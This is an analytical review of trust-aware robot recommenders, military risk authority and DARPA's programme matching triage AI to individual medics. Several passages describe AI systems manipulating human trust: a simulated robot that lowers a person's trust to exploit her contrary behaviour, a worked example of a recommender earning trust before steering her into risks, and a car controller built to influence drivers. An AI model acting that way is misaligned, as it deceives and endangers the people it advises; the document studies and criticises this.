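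In the chapter's simulations, Bhat and colleagues varied the mismatch between the weights that simulated people and their recommenders placed on health, and recorded trust at the end of the mission. Trust was lowest when a cautious person had a risk-taking recommender. The loss of trust was much greater when 70 per cent of sites were likely to contain a threat than when 30 per cent were, and at low threat levels even a badly matched recommender could keep a person's trust.

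The trust model explains why. A recommender that always advises against armour gives good advice whenever the building is empty. With Guo and Yang's example values, trust in it settles at about 0.78 if 10 per cent of buildings contain a gunman, but about 0.15 if 70 per cent do. The simulated people followed the same kind of trust model that the recommender assumed, so the result at low threat still needs a test with real people. The human experiment with a reported threat rate had gunmen at 57.5 per cent of sites, which is towards the high end of the threat range.

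Misreading a person can also cause problems. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) found in simulation that a machine coordinated better with a risk-sensitive partner, and complied better with her risk preferences, when it modelled her attitude to risk than when it assumed she was rational. In a study they summarise in *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025), they examined what happens when the model of the partner is wrong.

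The analysis covered 38 people, each of whom played seven games in which they and a robot pursued a target together. Some players were told of a high chance of a large penalty, to make them cautious, and others of a low chance of a small one, to make them bold. The robot's policy assumed either the player's attitude to risk or the opposite one. When it assumed the opposite one, teams scored lower, completed fewer games and took longer, and players rated the robot as less trustworthy. The mismatch also led teams with cautious players to take more risks and teams with bold players to take fewer.

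Smith and Zhang created these attitudes by telling people about the odds, and they excluded eight people who did not respond as intended. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about reacting to a partner's expectations than about reading a lifelong attitude to risk. It also compared a correct model only with an incorrect one, not with a sensible fixed objective. Still, it gives designers a reason to hesitate before replacing a good default with a doubtful estimate of the person's priority.

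None of these experiments tested a population so varied that no single default suits everyone, which is where adopting each person's priority should help most. The informed prior came from people much like the participants, and Bhat and Shi acknowledge that a prior this accurate would be harder to get for a more diverse group. Even among the 30 students, the default may have served a few people badly without this showing in the average.

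### Whose scale measures performance

The performance scores depend on the priorities that each participant stated on the slider, so they don't directly measure whether adoption made the team better at its job. Suppose two soldiers each finish with 60 per cent of their health and 10 per cent of their time left. For this same result, a participant who put a weight of 0.8 on health scores 50, and one who put 0.3 on it scores 25.

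This is a reasonable way to measure whether a mission went well by the participant's own standards, but it can't show whether it went well by anyone else's. An officer who needed the town searched quickly might rank the same missions differently. Participants also set the slider again before every mission, so a person's score could change because she had changed her mind.

Scores on this measure did not differ significantly in either experiment, although one might expect it to favour a robot that adopts the participant's weight, at least if her choices matched her slider. The adaptive learner scored 5.7 points above the non-learner with the uniform prior and 5.6 points below it with the informed prior. Bhat and Shi describe the first result as maintaining the same performance, which is a little too strong because, with 24 people and such widely varying scores, the experiment could easily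 have missed a real difference of several points.

The chapter plausibly explains the similar scores by noting that participants usually had enough information on their screens to decide without help. Bhat and colleagues think that people made much the same decisions whichever strategy the robot used, and that only the adaptive learner matched those decisions. They suggest that this agreement lowered workload and raised trust.

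If so, the adaptive learner mainly recommended what people were going to do anyway. A second opinion that agrees with you can make a job less tiring, but a machine that repeated every decision back to the participant would get 40 agreements out of 40 and add no information. The recommender had extra information about the sites, so some of its most useful advice should have been what participants didn't expect.

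### From trust to justification

People trust a robot more when it adopts their priorities, which is a reason for it to do so, though not a conclusive one. A soldier who ignores good advice gets no protection from it, and lower workload and frustration are worth having in themselves. But the participants were protecting an avatar, and people may place their trust differently when their own bodies are at risk.

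Even if the trust results carried over to real soldiers, they would be the wrong kind of reason for a robot to adopt a soldier's priority. In the informed-prior experiment, people trusted the system equally whether or not it adopted their weight, so if trust were the justification, there would have been no reason to adopt it. But someone who thinks soldiers are entitled to decide which risks to take with their own bodies would still want each soldier's weight to count, even if the designers' weight happened to be close. A rise in trust from 0.42 to 0.65 would also not persuade someone who thinks the decision belongs to a commander.

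People can also trust a robot more for bad reasons. Bhat and Shi mention a rehabilitation robot that must balance a patient's tolerance for pain against her long-term recovery. A patient might well trust the robot more if it let her skip the painful exercises, but walk less well a year later as a result. In the 24-person experiment, participants felt they had performed better with the adaptive learner, although their measured performance was not significantly better.

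*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) found that the scenario with an unreliable robot had the highest trust and the worst performance, while the most productive scenario had the lowest trust. A simulation can't show how often this happens with real people, but it shows that a designer who maximised trust could choose the worst-performing robot.

Bhat and colleagues question whether a person's own values are always best for the team's task. They suggest looking for a middle ground between full adoption and none, especially for extremely risk-averse people. A designer could, for example, average the learned weight with a default. That might produce better advice, but someone would still have to decide how much the person's priorities count in the average, and measurements of trust would not provide the answer.

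### Learning a priority in order to steer

The two learning strategies collect the same evidence about a person and make the same kind of estimate. The adaptive learner uses that estimate to pursue her priorities, while the non-adaptive learner pursues the designers' priorities and uses the estimate to predict how she will respond. She would probably want to know which one she was dealing with, but she can't find out by asking what data the machine collects.

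An adviser that serves a person's priorities can still disagree with her choices. Bhat and Shi cite simulations by Milli and colleagues in which a robot did better by following its estimate of a person's underlying preferences than by obeying her orders when she was not fully rational. If a soldier who cares a great deal about her health misreads a 90 per cent threat as 9 per cent, the adviser should still recommend armour.

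Using a person's priorities to predict her behaviour can be harmless. To stop in time, a delivery robot might predict that a hurried pedestrian will step into its path. The practice becomes a problem when a machine uses the prediction to steer a person towards a goal she does not share, in a way she would object to if she understood it.

A 2021 simulation from Yang's group shows how a robot can come to manipulate a person's trust without anyone intending it. The robot in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* predicted that a distrustful person would do the opposite of what it advised. Very low trust was therefore almost as useful to it as very high trust, because both made the person's behaviour predictable. The least useful trust level was around 0.5. Below that, the highest-scoring strategy was to lower trust further and then exploit the person's tendency to do the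 opposite.

Because a failure moved trust twice as far as a success, the best strategy sometimes lowered trust even from a starting level slightly above 0.5. The robot acted solely on its reward function, which counted only health and time, so it incurred no penalty for deliberately giving someone bad advice.

The results were good for the mission. With the more accurate version of the robot, simulated teams that started with trust at 0.33 finished at 0.22 and averaged −768 points. That was slightly better than the −798 averaged by teams whose trust started at 0.67 and finished at 0.60. Adding a reward for gaining trust raised the distrustful teams' final trust to 0.35 but lowered their score to −833, so a designer who looked only at the mission score would have kept the manipulative robot.

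Manipulation also depended on correctly predicting how people behave. When the simulated people started out distrustful but ignored bad advice instead of doing the opposite, the robot that predicted they would do the opposite averaged −809, while one that predicted their behavior correctly averaged −711.

Bhat and colleagues claim only that the newer behaviour rule prevents this kind of manipulation when the robot's weights match the person's. A recommender with different weights can still have a reason to build up trust and exploit it later.

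Suppose a non-adaptive learner gives health a fixed weight of 0.3 and has learned that the participant gives it 0.8. As in the earlier example, the penalty before weighting is 1 for a wound and 0.3 for a delay.

1. At a site with a 65 per cent threat, the recommender's own weights slightly favour going in unprotected, which has an expected cost of 0.195 against 0.21 for the armour.
2. By the participant's weights, advice to use armour will turn out well 65 per cent of the time, and advice against it only 35 per cent. Recommending armour therefore costs the recommender very little and will probably gain her trust.
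3. At later sites with a 20 per cent threat, the recommender's weights clearly favour going in unprotected, while the participant would usually choose armour for herself. The extra trust makes her more likely to follow the advice and leave it behind.

If trust starts at 0.5 and changes by Guo and Yang's example amounts, the gains at three of the later sites are enough to make up for the small loss at the first. Every piece of advice could look sincere. The participant would receive cautious advice that suited her, trust the recommender more, and then take risks she would otherwise have refused.

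There is no evidence that the robot built up trust in the experiments in order to use it later. With the uniform prior, the non-adaptive learner finished with an average trust of only 0.35, so it had little to use. But engineers do build machines that earn trust before using it. Bhat and Shi describe a robot arm that moved easy objects first and switched to harder ones once the person trusted it enough not to interrupt. That seems harmless if the robot and the person both want the table cleared, but much less so if they disagree about how much danger the person should accept.

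In a more recent paper, *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) designed a car controller with the explicit goal of influencing a human driver. The car repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. The controller estimates how much weight she currently gives to making progress and to avoiding a collision, and whether she expects the car to back down. It then plans manoeuvres that keep her from expecting the car to back down, so that she continues to yield.

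The designers choose a number between 0 and 1 that sets the controller's trade-off between influence over the driver and the driver's trust. Mun and colleagues tested the controller in simulation, with human participants and on real vehicles. It performed about as well as controllers that keep their influence by being unpredictable, and people trusted it significantly more.

There is a fair case for some influence of this kind. Drivers learn to take advantage of a car that always gives way, and such a car may have trouble merging. Human drivers also signal that they intend to go first. But the person whose weights the controller estimates is outside the car and bears some of the risk, and the car goes first partly by using her concern for safety to make her give up time. Her trusting this controller more than an erratic one does not show that she would agree to being influenced this way.

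### When advice changes the priority

A machine can also change the priorities it measures. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) followed 62 US military cadets who worked for three months in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a humanoid robot as their adviser and 21 with a person.

At the end, the cadets faced a hypothetical choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They answered first without advice, then after written advice to minimise total deaths, and finally after advice to minimise civilian deaths, even though more soldiers would die.

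Thirty cadets changed their answer after the first piece of advice: 20 of the 41 with a robot adviser and 10 of the 21 with a human one. When the advice reversed, 28 of those 30 changed again. In the end, 16 of the 30 were back at their original answer. The study found no significant difference between the robot's influence and the human's, although a moderate difference could go undetected in groups this small.

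The robot could influence cadets who did not trust it as a moral guide. One cadet wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer," and others made similar comments. Yet the group with the robot adviser as a whole changed its answers about as often as the group with the human adviser. Few cadets in either group said they were simply following the adviser. Cadets usually explained their new answers by citing the number of lives saved or the duty to protect civilians.

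The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. It also used a single imaginary dilemma, and the cadets may have changed their answers without changing their values. But a system that measured their priorities after the first piece of advice would have recorded many of them as more willing to sacrifice civilians than they had been a few minutes earlier. If it then adopted those priorities, it would partly be adopting its own recommendation.

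The search mission could have the same problem, because the participant always sees the advice before she chooses. Designers could reduce it by asking for her choice at some sites before showing a recommendation. This would take time, and her first answer would not always best reflect what she values. If a soldier changes her mind after hearing a good reason for caution, a system that held her to her earlier answer would serve her badly. The cadet study recommends presenting competing considerations together, so that a person's answer depends less on which one she heard last.

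## Whether a soldier's own priority should count under command

In the search mission, each participant decided how much her health mattered relative to speed. Real soldiers have commanders, who tell them where to go, when to be there and often how much danger to accept. A recommender that adopts a soldier's own priority may therefore be acting on a choice that belongs to her commander.

### Who may accept which risk

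The U.S. Army's *Risk Management* (2021), a manual also known as ATP 5-19, sets out a procedure for such choices. Planners grade each hazard by how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be. "Catastrophic" harm includes a death, but also the complete failure of the mission. "Critical" harm includes severe injury, "moderate" harm includes minor injury, and "negligible" harm needs first aid at most. The two grades together give the level of risk:

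| Severity | Frequent | Likely | Occasional | Seldom | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Extremely high | Extremely high | High | High | Medium |
| Critical | Extremely high | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Moderate | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Negligible | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Planners then look for controls, the manual's term for ways to remove the hazard or reduce its risk, and grade the hazard again as if the controls were in place. The commander's orders state a risk tolerance, the highest level of remaining risk that subordinates may accept. A leader who cannot reduce the risk to that level must pass the decision up the chain of command.

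The manual leaves it to other regulations and local policies to set who may accept each level of risk. One such policy, USAG Fort Jackson's *Commander Risk Management and Risk Acceptance Authority*, covers events at an Army training base. Division chiefs may accept low risk, directors moderate risk, the garrison commander high risk, and the commanding general extremely high risk. On an older training form, Cadet Command's *Risk Assessment and Risk Management Countermeasure Worksheet* (2001), low risk needs approval from a battalion commander, moderate risk from a brigade commander, and high risk from the commanding general or a deputy. The form marks extremely high risk "not applicable". Neither document governs combat, but both require approval from more senior people for greater risks.

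An individual soldier's main job in this system is to spot hazards and report them. The manual accepts that soldiers must sometimes make risk decisions themselves, but only within their orders. Off duty, they make their own risk decisions, such as whether to climb a dangerous rock face. On duty, a soldier can leave the armoured robot behind only if her orders allow it.

The manual also limits commanders. One of its principles is to "accept no unnecessary risk", meaning any risk that contributes nothing meaningful to the mission or needlessly endangers lives or resources. Commanders may still accept a very high risk if they judge that the benefits outweigh the potential losses.

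### Grading the search mission

A gunman could kill an unprotected soldier, so the severity is catastrophic. The manual calls a harmful event frequent if it will occur given about 500 exposures. If a drone reports a 10 per cent chance of a gunman, that implies one encounter in every ten entries, far more often than the manual's threshold. Going in without the armour is therefore an extremely high risk at both a 10 per cent site and a 90 per cent site. If planners treated the loss of 5 health points as a minor injury, the risk at both sites would drop to high.

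Real armour, unlike simulated armour, could fail, and a possible death counts as medium risk even when it is unlikely. An order that allowed only low risk would therefore rule out the search, with or without the robot.

The table shows how far up the chain of command the decision has to go, but not whether 15 seconds are worth a 10 per cent chance of meeting a gunman. A soldier has no time to consult a general at each of 40 doors. The manual allows for quick mental assessments when time is short, and a recommender with a weight could help with those.

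The rule against unnecessary risk narrows the choice considerably. Suppose that everything except deploying the armour takes 18 of the mission's 25 minutes. The other 7 minutes are enough for 28 deployments, so the soldier has to enter 12 of the 40 sites unprotected to finish on time. She should choose the 12 with the lowest threat. If each has a 10 per cent chance of a gunman, she will meet 1.2 on average at those sites, compared with nearly 11 if each has a 90 per cent chance. Skipping the armour at a thirteenth site would expose her to more risk to save time the mission doesn't need.

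This calculation did not use the soldier's own priority. That priority would matter only if finishing early had some value or finishing late were acceptable. A commander who sets a strict deadline has already largely decided how to weigh safety against speed, perhaps without noticing.

### The soldier's claim and the commander's

The soldier's best argument for setting the weight between safety and speed herself is that she is the one who could be shot. She also knows things about herself that the drone cannot detect, such as a twisted ankle or a second night without sleep. If a bad ankle makes an encounter more dangerous, the system should raise its estimate of the harm, but it can do this whoever sets the weight. Only her stake in the outcome and the general argument from autonomy support letting her set it.

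A soldier's injury also affects other people, because someone has to treat her and carry her out. At a site with a 10 per cent chance of injury, using the armour takes 15 seconds but saves time on average if each casualty delays the search by more than two and a half minutes. A commander who cared only about speed would then order her to use it. The simulation leaves out this delay, because a wound in it reduces health but takes no time.

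The commander argues that a slow search can endanger people the soldier cannot see, since another unit may be waiting under fire for the town to be cleared. This is a good reason for the commander to have the final say, but the danger elsewhere must be high to justify skipping the armour. At a 10 per cent site, the armour prevents 0.1 injuries on average. If injuries count equally, the 15-second delay does more harm than good only if the other unit is suffering more than 0.4 injuries a minute, or 24 an hour. A company in a heavy firefight might suffer injuries that fast, but one waiting behind a wall would not.

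Commanders are also accountable for the trade-off. *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield* (DeWees, Umphres and Tung, 2021) proposes that machines list the options, work out the possible results and estimate their probabilities, while people decide how much each result is worth. The three Air Force officers expect that commanders will have to put such judgements in writing, for example by acknowledging a 12 per cent chance that someone will not survive and stating that the target is worth it. If the system instead inferred the weight given to a soldier's safety from her behaviour, no commander would have made that judgement, and if she died, her commander could say that the system had only followed her wishes.

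Letting soldiers set their own priorities also raises a problem of equal treatment. Suppose two soldiers search 20 sites each, all with a 20 per cent chance of a gunman. With the costs used earlier, a soldier who puts a weight of 0.8 on health uses the armour every time and meets no gunman unprotected. One who puts 0.3 on health never uses it and meets four unprotected on average. She finishes five minutes sooner, but if they search at the same time, the mission still ends when the cautious soldier finishes. Her extra risk does not shorten the mission unless she takes over some of the other soldier's sites, which exposes her even more.

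A commander who can see each soldier's learned weights will also be tempted to send a soldier who favors speed over safety to the most dangerous buildings. The soldier might not object, but whether that makes the assignment fair depends on how freely she came to prefer speed.

### Whether the preference is her own

*What are the core military values*, a training page produced with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory for people who build military AI, explains that armed forces encourage their members to put the mission, the team and the country above themselves, and promote those who consistently do so. The British Army's values include courage and selfless commitment. A soldier who wants to be promoted may therefore feel pressure to set aside their own priority when using a slider to choose between saving health and saving time.

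A bold choice can still be voluntary despite this influence. A soldier who hurries because she cares about the platoon waiting outside may stand by that choice for the rest of her life. It would be insulting to dismiss her priority as the product of training, since most people's values are shaped by outside influences. The doubtful case is a soldier who would choose more protection if nobody were watching.

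An army could check for this by asking soldiers to set the slider twice, once under their own names and once in confidence. If the named settings leaned much further towards speed, they would partly reflect what soldiers think their superiors want. The army could also compare settings made before and after soldiers learned what their comrades had chosen. Confidentiality would be harder to keep during a mission, because everyone can see the robot approach the door and how long it takes.

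Because soldiers are rewarded for boldness, a soldier loses some standing by asking for more protection, so that request is better evidence of what she wants than a request for more speed. Her commander may still overrule her if the mission needs the time, just as he may order a reckless soldier to use the armour. But if he can't say what the saved time is for, the risk is unnecessary by the Army's own definition, and her objection should prevail.

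The soldier should be able to make that objection without refusing an order. The British training page treats obedience as fundamental but not absolute, and recommends that military AI support professional dissent. A recommender could support it by recording each site where the soldier would have used the armour but her orders ruled it out. Her superiors could later see how often they had overruled her and whether the time saved had been worth the risk.

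### When a commander's goals conflict

A system that ignored the soldier's priority could learn the commander's instead. *Regulating Autonomous Agents facing Conflicting Objectives* (Smith and Dodd, 2011) gives some reason to think this could work. It reports that in simulation experiments, competent British commanders mostly acted like expected-utility maximisers, meaning they weighted the value of each possible result by its probability and chose the option with the highest total. A system needs such consistency to infer a commander's priorities from behaviour.

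The exception was when the immediate mission conflicted with the wider campaign, so that one option served the mission, another served the campaign, and none served both well. Smith and Dodd (2012) write in the published version of their paper that the apparent rationality of even experienced commanders then "often evaporates". Some commanders became hypervigilant, a state close to panic, or avoided deciding. Smith and Dodd cite these experiments without giving the number of commanders or how often they behaved this way. Their own contribution is a mathematical account of when this is likely to happen.

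In the model, a commander picks an intensity of action. More intensity improves the chance of tactical success and harms the campaign. What he chooses depends on a quantity that Smith and Dodd call his daring:

daring = log(tactical weight ÷ campaign weight) + log(possible tactical gain ÷ possible campaign gain)

The gain for each goal is the improvement he expects from the worst result to the best. A commander who weights the goals equally but expects twice as much gain from the tactical goal is exactly as daring as one who gives it twice the weight and expects equal gains. Software that observed only their choices could not tell them apart. If it inferred a two-to-one weight from the first commander's choices and used it on a mission with different expected gains, it would be treating his forecast as his values.

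Smith and Dodd's example is a battle group that must evacuate civilians from two districts of a city and then secure two others. Both tasks may run into delays, and the commander has to divide a fixed amount of spare time between them in advance. Neither task counts unless his troops complete it. In a simple version of the model, the chance that *t* hours are enough to cover a task's delays is

(*t* / (*t* + λ))²

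where a larger λ means that longer delays are likely. With two spare hours, the chances of completing each task are as follows:

| Delays | One hour for each task | Both hours for one task |
|---|---|---|
| Short (λ = 0.5) | 44% and 44% | 64% and 0% |
| Long (λ = 4) | 4% and 4% | 11% and 0% |

A commander who values the tasks equally should split the time if the delays are short, but splitting it is the worst choice if they are long. When delays are long, a commander who puts a weight of 0.51 on securing the districts should spend both hours on that task, while one who puts 0.49 on it should spend both on the evacuation. With short delays, the same two commanders would choose plans that differed by less than three minutes.

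A system that copies a commander's weights is least reliable when his goals conflict. If he panics, his choices are poor evidence of his priorities. Even if he stays calm, an error of 0.02 in the estimated weight could make the system leave behind the civilians he meant to evacuate. Collecting more of his past decisions would not help much if they came from easier missions. A sensible system would detect when two very different plans had almost the same score and prompt him to choose.

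Smith and Dodd suggest that senior command deal with the problem before the mission starts. It can allow enough time for both tasks, so that a compromise is worth choosing. It can also tell the commander that securing the districts has no value unless the civilians have been evacuated first. He should then finish the evacuation before turning to the districts, however he weighs the two. Rewriting the order this way takes less effort than measuring a commander's priorities, and it works without that measurement.

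### A range set by command

Command can give the soldier some say without handing her the whole decision by setting, for each mission, the lowest and highest weight that the recommender may put on health. The soldier's own priority applies within that range. If her weight falls outside it, the recommender uses the nearest permitted value.

Suppose command lets each soldier choose a weight on health from 0.5 to 0.8. With the earlier costs of 1 for a wound and 0.3 for a delay, the recommender would advise armour for everyone when the threat was above 30 per cent and for nobody when it was below 7.5 per cent. In between, the advice would depend on the soldier's chosen weight. At a 10 per cent site, it would favour armour only for soldiers whose weight was above 0.75. Command should probably write the range as threat levels, because few officers will know intuitively what a weight of 0.5 means.

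This fits the way armies already divide authority. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) distinguishes command, which sets the intent and initial conditions, from control, which adjusts them as events unfold. Setting the range is part of command, and choosing within it at each door is part of control. DeWees and colleagues add that a written trade-off may give subordinates more freedom, since they can act on the commander's values when he is out of reach. They recommend testing his numbers on hypothetical choices, because the numbers are wrong if they don't match his preferences. For example, a commander who values sinking an enemy carrier at 1,000 points and losing a fighter at −500 should be indifferent between sinking one carrier with no losses and sinking two carriers while losing two fighters.

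Whoever sets the range has to understand the danger, and headquarters may not. An article from a U.S. Army training team describes a staff that failed to anticipate where its forces would take losses and struggled to stop those losses. Another U.S. Army article argues that the risk management process is not working effectively. If the people who set the range in the morning misjudged the town, a soldier could not correct their mistake in the afternoon unless she could get the range changed quickly.

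Limiting the danger of each choice also does not limit a soldier's total danger. A soldier who goes unprotected into 20 sites, each with a 10 per cent threat, stays within the allowed range every time but has an 88 per cent chance of meeting at least one gunman. The Army's manual allows for this by letting a commander rate a whole mission as riskier than any single hazard in it. The recommender would likewise need a cap on each soldier's total exposure, which would also stop bolder soldiers from taking on too much of the danger.

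A range does little to protect soldiers from pressure by superiors and comrades. Once soldiers know the lowest weight on safety that command permits, the ambitious ones may treat it as the expected setting. Command could instead choose a default and let soldiers change it only to increase protection. A soldier who sincerely wanted to go faster would lose some freedom, but if the mission needed more speed, her commander could order it and take responsibility for the result.

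When a small difference in priorities can reverse the plan, command has to decide which goal comes first instead of allowing a range. In the evacuation example with long delays, even a narrow range from 0.45 to 0.55 would allow one commander to spend all his spare time on the civilians and his neighbour to spend none.

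## Military medics and AI matched to their own decisions

In the Moment, a DARPA programme, measures how individual medics make choices such as whether to spend ten minutes on one casualty while others wait, and sets an AI to choose as they would. Much like the drone's recommender, the AI adopts a person's priorities. A soldier who leaves the armoured robot behind mainly endangers herself, but the people whose lives depend on a medic's priorities are mostly patients, who had no say in setting them.

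### Decisions without an answer key

The programme began in March 2022 with DARPA's call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)*. DARPA wanted algorithms that could make decisions without a person approving each one ("human-off-the-loop") in fields such as combat triage (deciding which casualties to treat first). It was interested in "difficult domains", where trusted experts disagree and no right answer exists.

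Engineers usually test software against agreed answers, such as whether a photograph shows a dog. When two good medics would treat different patients first, there is no agreed answer, so DARPA proposed comparing the AI with a particular person instead. Researchers measure the priorities behind that person's decisions, give the AI the same priorities, and score how closely its decisions match the person's. Turek (2024), the programme's manager, hopes to base trust on this alignment score, and he defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the algorithm.

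DARPA's 2022 call was about modelling "trusted humans". In its more recent summary, *In the Moment*, the agency asks whether matching an AI to individuals makes them more willing to delegate. The difference matters because an AI that copies a respected expert passes on the judgement of someone with a good record, while one that copies whoever is about to delegate passes on that person's judgement, good or bad.

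DARPA calls the measured priorities key decision-maker attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four of them:

- **Personal safety:** how much a medic prioritises her own safety when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay:** how much she prioritises looking for more casualties over treating the ones she has.
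- **Merit focus:** how much she ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- **Affiliation focus:** how much she favours patients connected with her own military unit.

The list of attributes may change. DARPA (2025) told prospective contractors that it was looking for attributes that generalise and predict trust. An attribute can meet both criteria even if no medic should act on it. Affiliation focus, for example, meets them if medics who favour their own unit trust an AI that does the same.

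### From answers to a score

To measure an attribute, researchers give the medic written scenarios and ask what she would do. McVay and colleagues do not give their scoring formula, but the simplest one would count answers. Suppose eight questions each describe a wounded attacker and a wounded victim, with the attacker's injuries slightly to much worse than the victim's. A medic who treats the victim first in six of them would score 0.75 for merit focus.

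A count loses some information. One medic might treat the victim first in the four cases where the attacker is only slightly worse off, and the attacker first in the other four. Another might choose at random. Both could score 0.5, but only the first has a priority that an AI could copy. The first medic's answers also show how much worse off the attacker must be for urgency to outweigh blame, which is more useful than the score.

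McVay and colleagues checked their scores in virtual reality, where participants could move around and treat casualties in any order. The scores predicted several kinds of behaviour, including treatment order, evacuation decisions and reactions to a threat. This is some reassurance that the written answers reflected how participants would behave, although the published summary does not give the size of the effects.

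An earlier set of scenarios shows how hard it is to write a question that measures only one thing. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios for *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024), covering six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, moral desert and utilitarianism. Each scenario's writer labelled its answers as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels.

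In one of the risk-aversion scenarios, six casualties arrive at a field hospital where the medic has one inexperienced assistant. She can treat three patients herself, giving them a high chance of survival, and leave the other three to the assistant with a low chance. Or the two can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues define risk aversion as a preference for less variation in expected outcomes, and label splitting the patients as the risk-averse choice.

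Whether that label is right depends on which outcome is measured. Suppose high, moderate and low mean 80, 50 and 20 per cent, and that each patient's survival is independent of the others'. Both plans then save three people on average. The chance that at most one survives is about 6 per cent if the medic splits the patients and 11 per cent if she doesn't. Splitting therefore makes the number of survivors more predictable, but it also makes the patients' chances much less equal.

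A medic might therefore choose to treat everyone together because she thinks all six have an equal claim on her skill, but she would be labelled risk-seeking. An AI matched to that label could then take risks with patients' lives in other situations, where equality was not a concern and she would have chosen the safer option.

When Hu and colleagues steered a language model towards high risk aversion, its answer was to split the patients, which matched the label. It explained that treating them all together would probably lower the overall survival rate. That would be a good reason even for someone who wasn't risk-averse, and it has little to do with variation. A reader who saw only the answer would have overestimated how well the model understood risk aversion.

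### Steering a language model to the score

The simplest way to steer a language model is to describe the desired priority in its instructions. Hu and colleagues wrote one description for the high end of each attribute and one for the low end. To make the result more reliable, they collected five answers with the desired description and five with the opposite one, then counted each of the second five as a vote against the option it chose.

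The best model, a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, gave the labelled answer 83 per cent of the time for high targets and 86 per cent for low ones, compared with about 50 per cent for each without steering. A model that ignores the target will average about 50 per cent across the two, because an answer that is right for one is usually wrong for the other.

Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, tested four newer models on the same scenarios with instructions alone and got averages between 66 and 75 per cent. On risk aversion, one of the four did no better than chance and another reached only 56 per cent. But only eight scenarios tested risk aversion, so a few different answers could change these figures a lot.

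High and low are crude targets for a person with a score of 0.3. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, give the language model a different job. It rates each option from 0 to 1 on every attribute, and ordinary arithmetic then selects the option closest to the person's scores. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences, as on a map. The following made-up example uses two attributes:

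| | Personal safety | Affiliation focus | Distance from the medic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The medic's own scores | 0.3 | 0.8 | |
| First treat a soldier from her unit, behind a wall | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| First treat a stranger with worse injuries, in the open | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.71 |

The AI would treat the soldier from her unit first. The stranger's worse injuries make no difference, because the distance includes only the attributes in the target. The formula also weights every attribute equally, although a medic may care much more about one than another. Adams and colleagues leave unequal weights to future work.

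The model's ratings do not depend on the person, so once it has rated the options, switching from one medic's priorities to another's takes only arithmetic. The matching is still rough. Adams and colleagues tested it on everyday moral questions and ratings of chatbot answers, not on triage. With targets that combined up to six attributes, their largest model picked the right option 59 per cent of the time on the moral questions and 68 per cent on the chatbot answers, where guessing would have got half right.

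### What the medics trusted

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and analysed results from 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions made by an AI with similar priorities, an AI with very different priorities and a baseline AI that had no target. Participants rated their trust in each decision-maker.

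Trust rose with alignment, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AI's target was a single attribute and 0.23 when it combined several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but alignment accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation). The rest presumably came from factors such as how much a person trusts anyone's decisions, or how sensible a particular decision looked.

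When participants had to choose between the aligned AI and the baseline, those willing to delegate chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time. This second result is compatible with the first but looks much stronger, because a forced choice removes differences in how generously people rate and counts a slight preference the same as a strong one.

The 85 per cent figure also excludes people who did not want to delegate, and McVay and colleagues do not report how many there were. If half the medics would rather have decided for themselves, that would matter more than which AI the others preferred.

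Kitware, a software company that built some of the programme's AI, has blurred this distinction in describing a target for the second phase, which extends the work to cyber security. Its *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives the target as raising the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60 to 85 per cent. Its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives it as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI by the same amount. The medics' forced choices meet the first target but are almost no evidence about the second.

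These results also do not show that patients would do better. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their alignment scores have no established link to clinical usefulness. As with the drone, users could trust the machine more because its decisions match their own, whether or not those decisions are right.

### The British trials

In October 2025, British researchers ran trials using DARPA's methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), describes the set-up. Participants answered scenarios on a computer and then worked through simulated mass-casualty events in virtual reality. They reviewed the decisions of a lead medic whose priorities either matched their own or clashed with them, and said whether they would delegate to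 that medic. The researchers told them only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

Dstl's announcement gives no results, and none seem to have appeared since. It says only that the trials should help answer questions about trust, and that more confidence in delegating could let medics treat larger groups faster.

Concealing the AI keeps participants' general opinion of machines from affecting their answers. DARPA (2022) planned a similar comparison, in which triage professionals would see decisions from an aligned algorithm, a baseline algorithm and a human without knowing which was which. This is a sensible way to test whether shared priorities matter on their own.

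But the trial can't show whether medics would hand patients over to an AI. People who delegate to a human colleague may assume that the colleague will notice a problem the scenario left out, reconsider if a patient gets worse, and answer for the result. They might not expect this of a machine, even if its record were identical. To measure that difference, Dstl would need to repeat the trial with participants who knew from the start that they were delegating to an AI.

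In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?*, participants described the qualities of human and computer decision-makers, and more often said the computers were unbiased. If an AI had copied a medic's preference for her own unit, a patient who would suspect favouritism in the medic might accept the same decision from the AI.

### A medic's own danger

The soldier's claim to set her own trade-off between safety and speed rested on the risk to her body. In most of a medic's choices, the patients bear the risk, and they can't take part in the decision if they are unconscious or haven't been found yet. Of the four attributes, only personal safety directly concerns the medic's own body.

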